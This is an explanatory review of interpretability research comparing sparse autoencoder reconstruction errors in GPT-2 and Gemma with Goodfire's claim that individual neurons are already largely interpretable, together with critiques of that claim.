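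Two of the results need checking. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that when Bloom ran GPT-2 on his dictionaries' reconstructions, the loss rose only from 3.3 to between 3.3 and 3.6. That makes it odd that the same dictionaries lose so much knowledge of cities. Bloom trained them on the residual stream as it enters each layer, whereas Chaudhary and Geiger describe their site as the stream after a layer. If they didn't correct for this, they applied each dictionary one layer too late. The squared error of Bloom's dictionary at layer 10 is about 160 times that of OpenAI's, which would fit such a mismatch.

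The 1 per cent for the second Apollo dictionary is also hard to explain. Copying its features produced the right country 86 per cent of the time, which could hardly have happened if its reconstruction had destroyed the knowledge.

### Errors that do more damage than random ones

A reconstruction error could be harmless noise or could contain something GPT-2 needs. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, compared each of Bloom's reconstructions with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. He measured the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between GPT-2's original next-token probabilities p and the new ones q:

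$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the original probabilities of two tokens are 0.8 and 0.2 and the new ones are 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.09. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Loss recovered, the more common measure, can miss such changes because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

Across 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it didn't depend on errors building up over a text. Its size was also unrelated to how common a token was, so rare tokens didn't explain it. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

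Random vectors were too weak a baseline for judging SAE errors. GPT-2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers are probably less sensitive to the directions with little variation. Suppose later layers respond to only 50 of the 768 dimensions. On average, 50/768 of a random error's squared length lies in those dimensions, so the part that later layers respond to is only about a quarter as long as the whole error. If an SAE error of the same total length lay entirely within those 50 dimensions, that part would be about four times as long.

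Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore repeated the comparison with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same covariance, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. These errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE error, and nearly the same at layer 6, though results varied between layers. Gurnee's ratios are sound as measurements, and they suggest that what the SAE leaves out is about as important to GPT-2, for its size, as ordinary activation content. But they don't show that SAE errors are unusually harmful.

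The features are also an incomplete description of GPT-2's activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by adding SAE features together. Moving a real activation a short distance hardly changes GPT-2's output, but the artificial ones lack this stable region, even when their features follow realistic statistics. The list of features seems to leave out something about how they combine, which a search for a single missing feature would not find.

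### What remains in the error of wider dictionaries

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looks more closely at which part of the error a wider dictionary removes in larger models. It studies Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper uses linear regression to predict each error from the activation, and splits the error into the part the regression predicts and the part it doesn't.

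A missing feature should mostly show up in the predictable part. If a dictionary has no feature for direction d, and no other feature covers that direction, the error contains (d · x)d, which is a linear function of x. An error that depends on which other features happen to fire is harder to predict in this way. With B as the fitted matrix, the unpredictable share of the variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=1-R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x}+Bx\big)$$

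The linear map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, with a smaller share in wider dictionaries. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as width grew, provided L0 was fixed. For example, if widening a dictionary lowered the total FVU from 0.30 to 0.22 while the nonlinear part stayed at 0.15, the linear part would fall from 0.15 to 0.07. Even a dictionary of unlimited width would then have an FVU of at least 0.15.

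Engels and colleagues conclude that the features a dictionary has yet to learn are mostly in the linear part of its error. They tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error from one 16K dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 points lower on automated explanation. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error can't be ignored as noise.

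A better encoder didn't solve the problem either. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best features on each token. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. SAEs on the preceding attention and MLP outputs and residual stream did somewhat better, each explaining 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. Larger dictionaries also tended to do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Similarly, Gurnee found that tokens with a large gap at one layer of GPT-2 often had one at other layers.

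The nonlinear error in the middle layers at a fixed L0 is therefore the gap that larger dictionaries don't close. Allowing more active features did reduce it, and in the other layers examined it also shrank somewhat with width. The plateau has been observed only up to the widths that Gemma Scope offers, and it is a hypothesis that it continues beyond them. The finding concerns the size of the dictionary, not the size of the language model.

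The analysis would be easy to repeat on GPT-2 small, since it requires only a linear regression. The layer 8 series would suit it because the dictionaries vary in width while their L0 hardly changes. If GPT-2's nonlinear error also stays constant as width grows, no increase in width would recover everything its dictionaries miss.

### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata questioned the reason for training SAEs. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now argues that researchers were misled because they studied small and early models with weak tools.

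Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after Cammarata changed the architecture and kept the model's size and training data the same.

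For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, and neurons in Qwen's MLPs have two because they can take large negative values as well as large positive ones.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to related meanings that a neuron picks up during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single function. Counting poles also makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron whose two poles have unrelated functions still has two clean poles.

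A companion paper from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives the methods in more detail. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so it doesn't directly check the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B. It has three main experiments:

- **Removing weak activations.** Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.
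- **Grouping a neuron's uses.** The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then clustered these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- **Testing descriptions.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict where the neuron fires. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

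Using the descriptions, a model could also simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, and these simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This test is harder than prediction against random text, where a description that is much too broad can still succeed. Grouping by use differs from grouping by meaning. Tigges and colleagues treat how similar the texts that activate a neuron are as a secondary question, so a neuron that fires on varied texts can still have one mode. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

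Much of the public excitement came from comparing the 90 per cent with an older figure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and the language model, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed since.

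A closer comparison suggests that the change of model explains the smaller part of the increase. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times, Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. If that is right, new tools and standards account for 68 of the 88 points between 1.7 and 90, and the change of model accounts for at most 20. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about 4 points either way, but a looser standard for what counts as one main meaning would affect the whole estimate.

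Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the supposedly clean neurons still look mixed to him. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that explaining part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete understanding, since neurons may do something different in combination.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* provides some independent support for working with neurons, reporting that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But a sparse basis is not necessarily readable, and the neurons the paper grouped under labels such as "Dallas" fitted those labels only roughly.

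If Cammarata is right that every neuron has a single function, SAEs on MLP activations lose much of their purpose. Dictionaries for the residual stream could still be useful, because there is no reason to expect its individual dimensions to be meaningful. Most GPT-2 dictionaries, including Bloom's, are of this kind. Neurons would also give researchers another way to investigate a missing feature. If an MLP neuron in GPT-2 small responds to a concept and affects later layers, the model has learned that concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

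GPT-2 small has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so one could describe all of them and test the descriptions the same way as those of SAE features. The comparison would need both random texts and texts that nearly match each description, with random directions as a control. It would also show whether Goodfire's 70 per cent figure applies to GPT-2 small, which has a twelfth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

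### What one can carry over to larger models

The order of the tests applies to any language model, as does the need to check a reconstruction on the task itself, because average loss can rise only slightly even when the reconstruction drops a particular kind of knowledge. At least for facts about cities, supervised directions outperform SAE features both in GPT-2 small and in the RAVEL results for Gemma 2 2B.

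SAE errors do about as much damage as realistic errors of equal size, but this has been measured only in GPT-2. The comparison needs to be repeated in larger models using directions taken from each model's own activations, since massive activations could distort the result. The OpenAI dictionary preserved facts better than Bloom's, but this doesn't show that TopK will do so elsewhere, because the dictionaries differ in more than their training recipe and may have been compared at different layers.

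The breakdown of GPT-2 dictionaries after 128 tokens is the least likely problem to carry over to other models. Pythia dictionaries work better on longer texts, and Engels and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope on contexts of 1,024 tokens. The conclusions about mixed neurons need retesting even for GPT-2, using the same standard and tools for old and new models.
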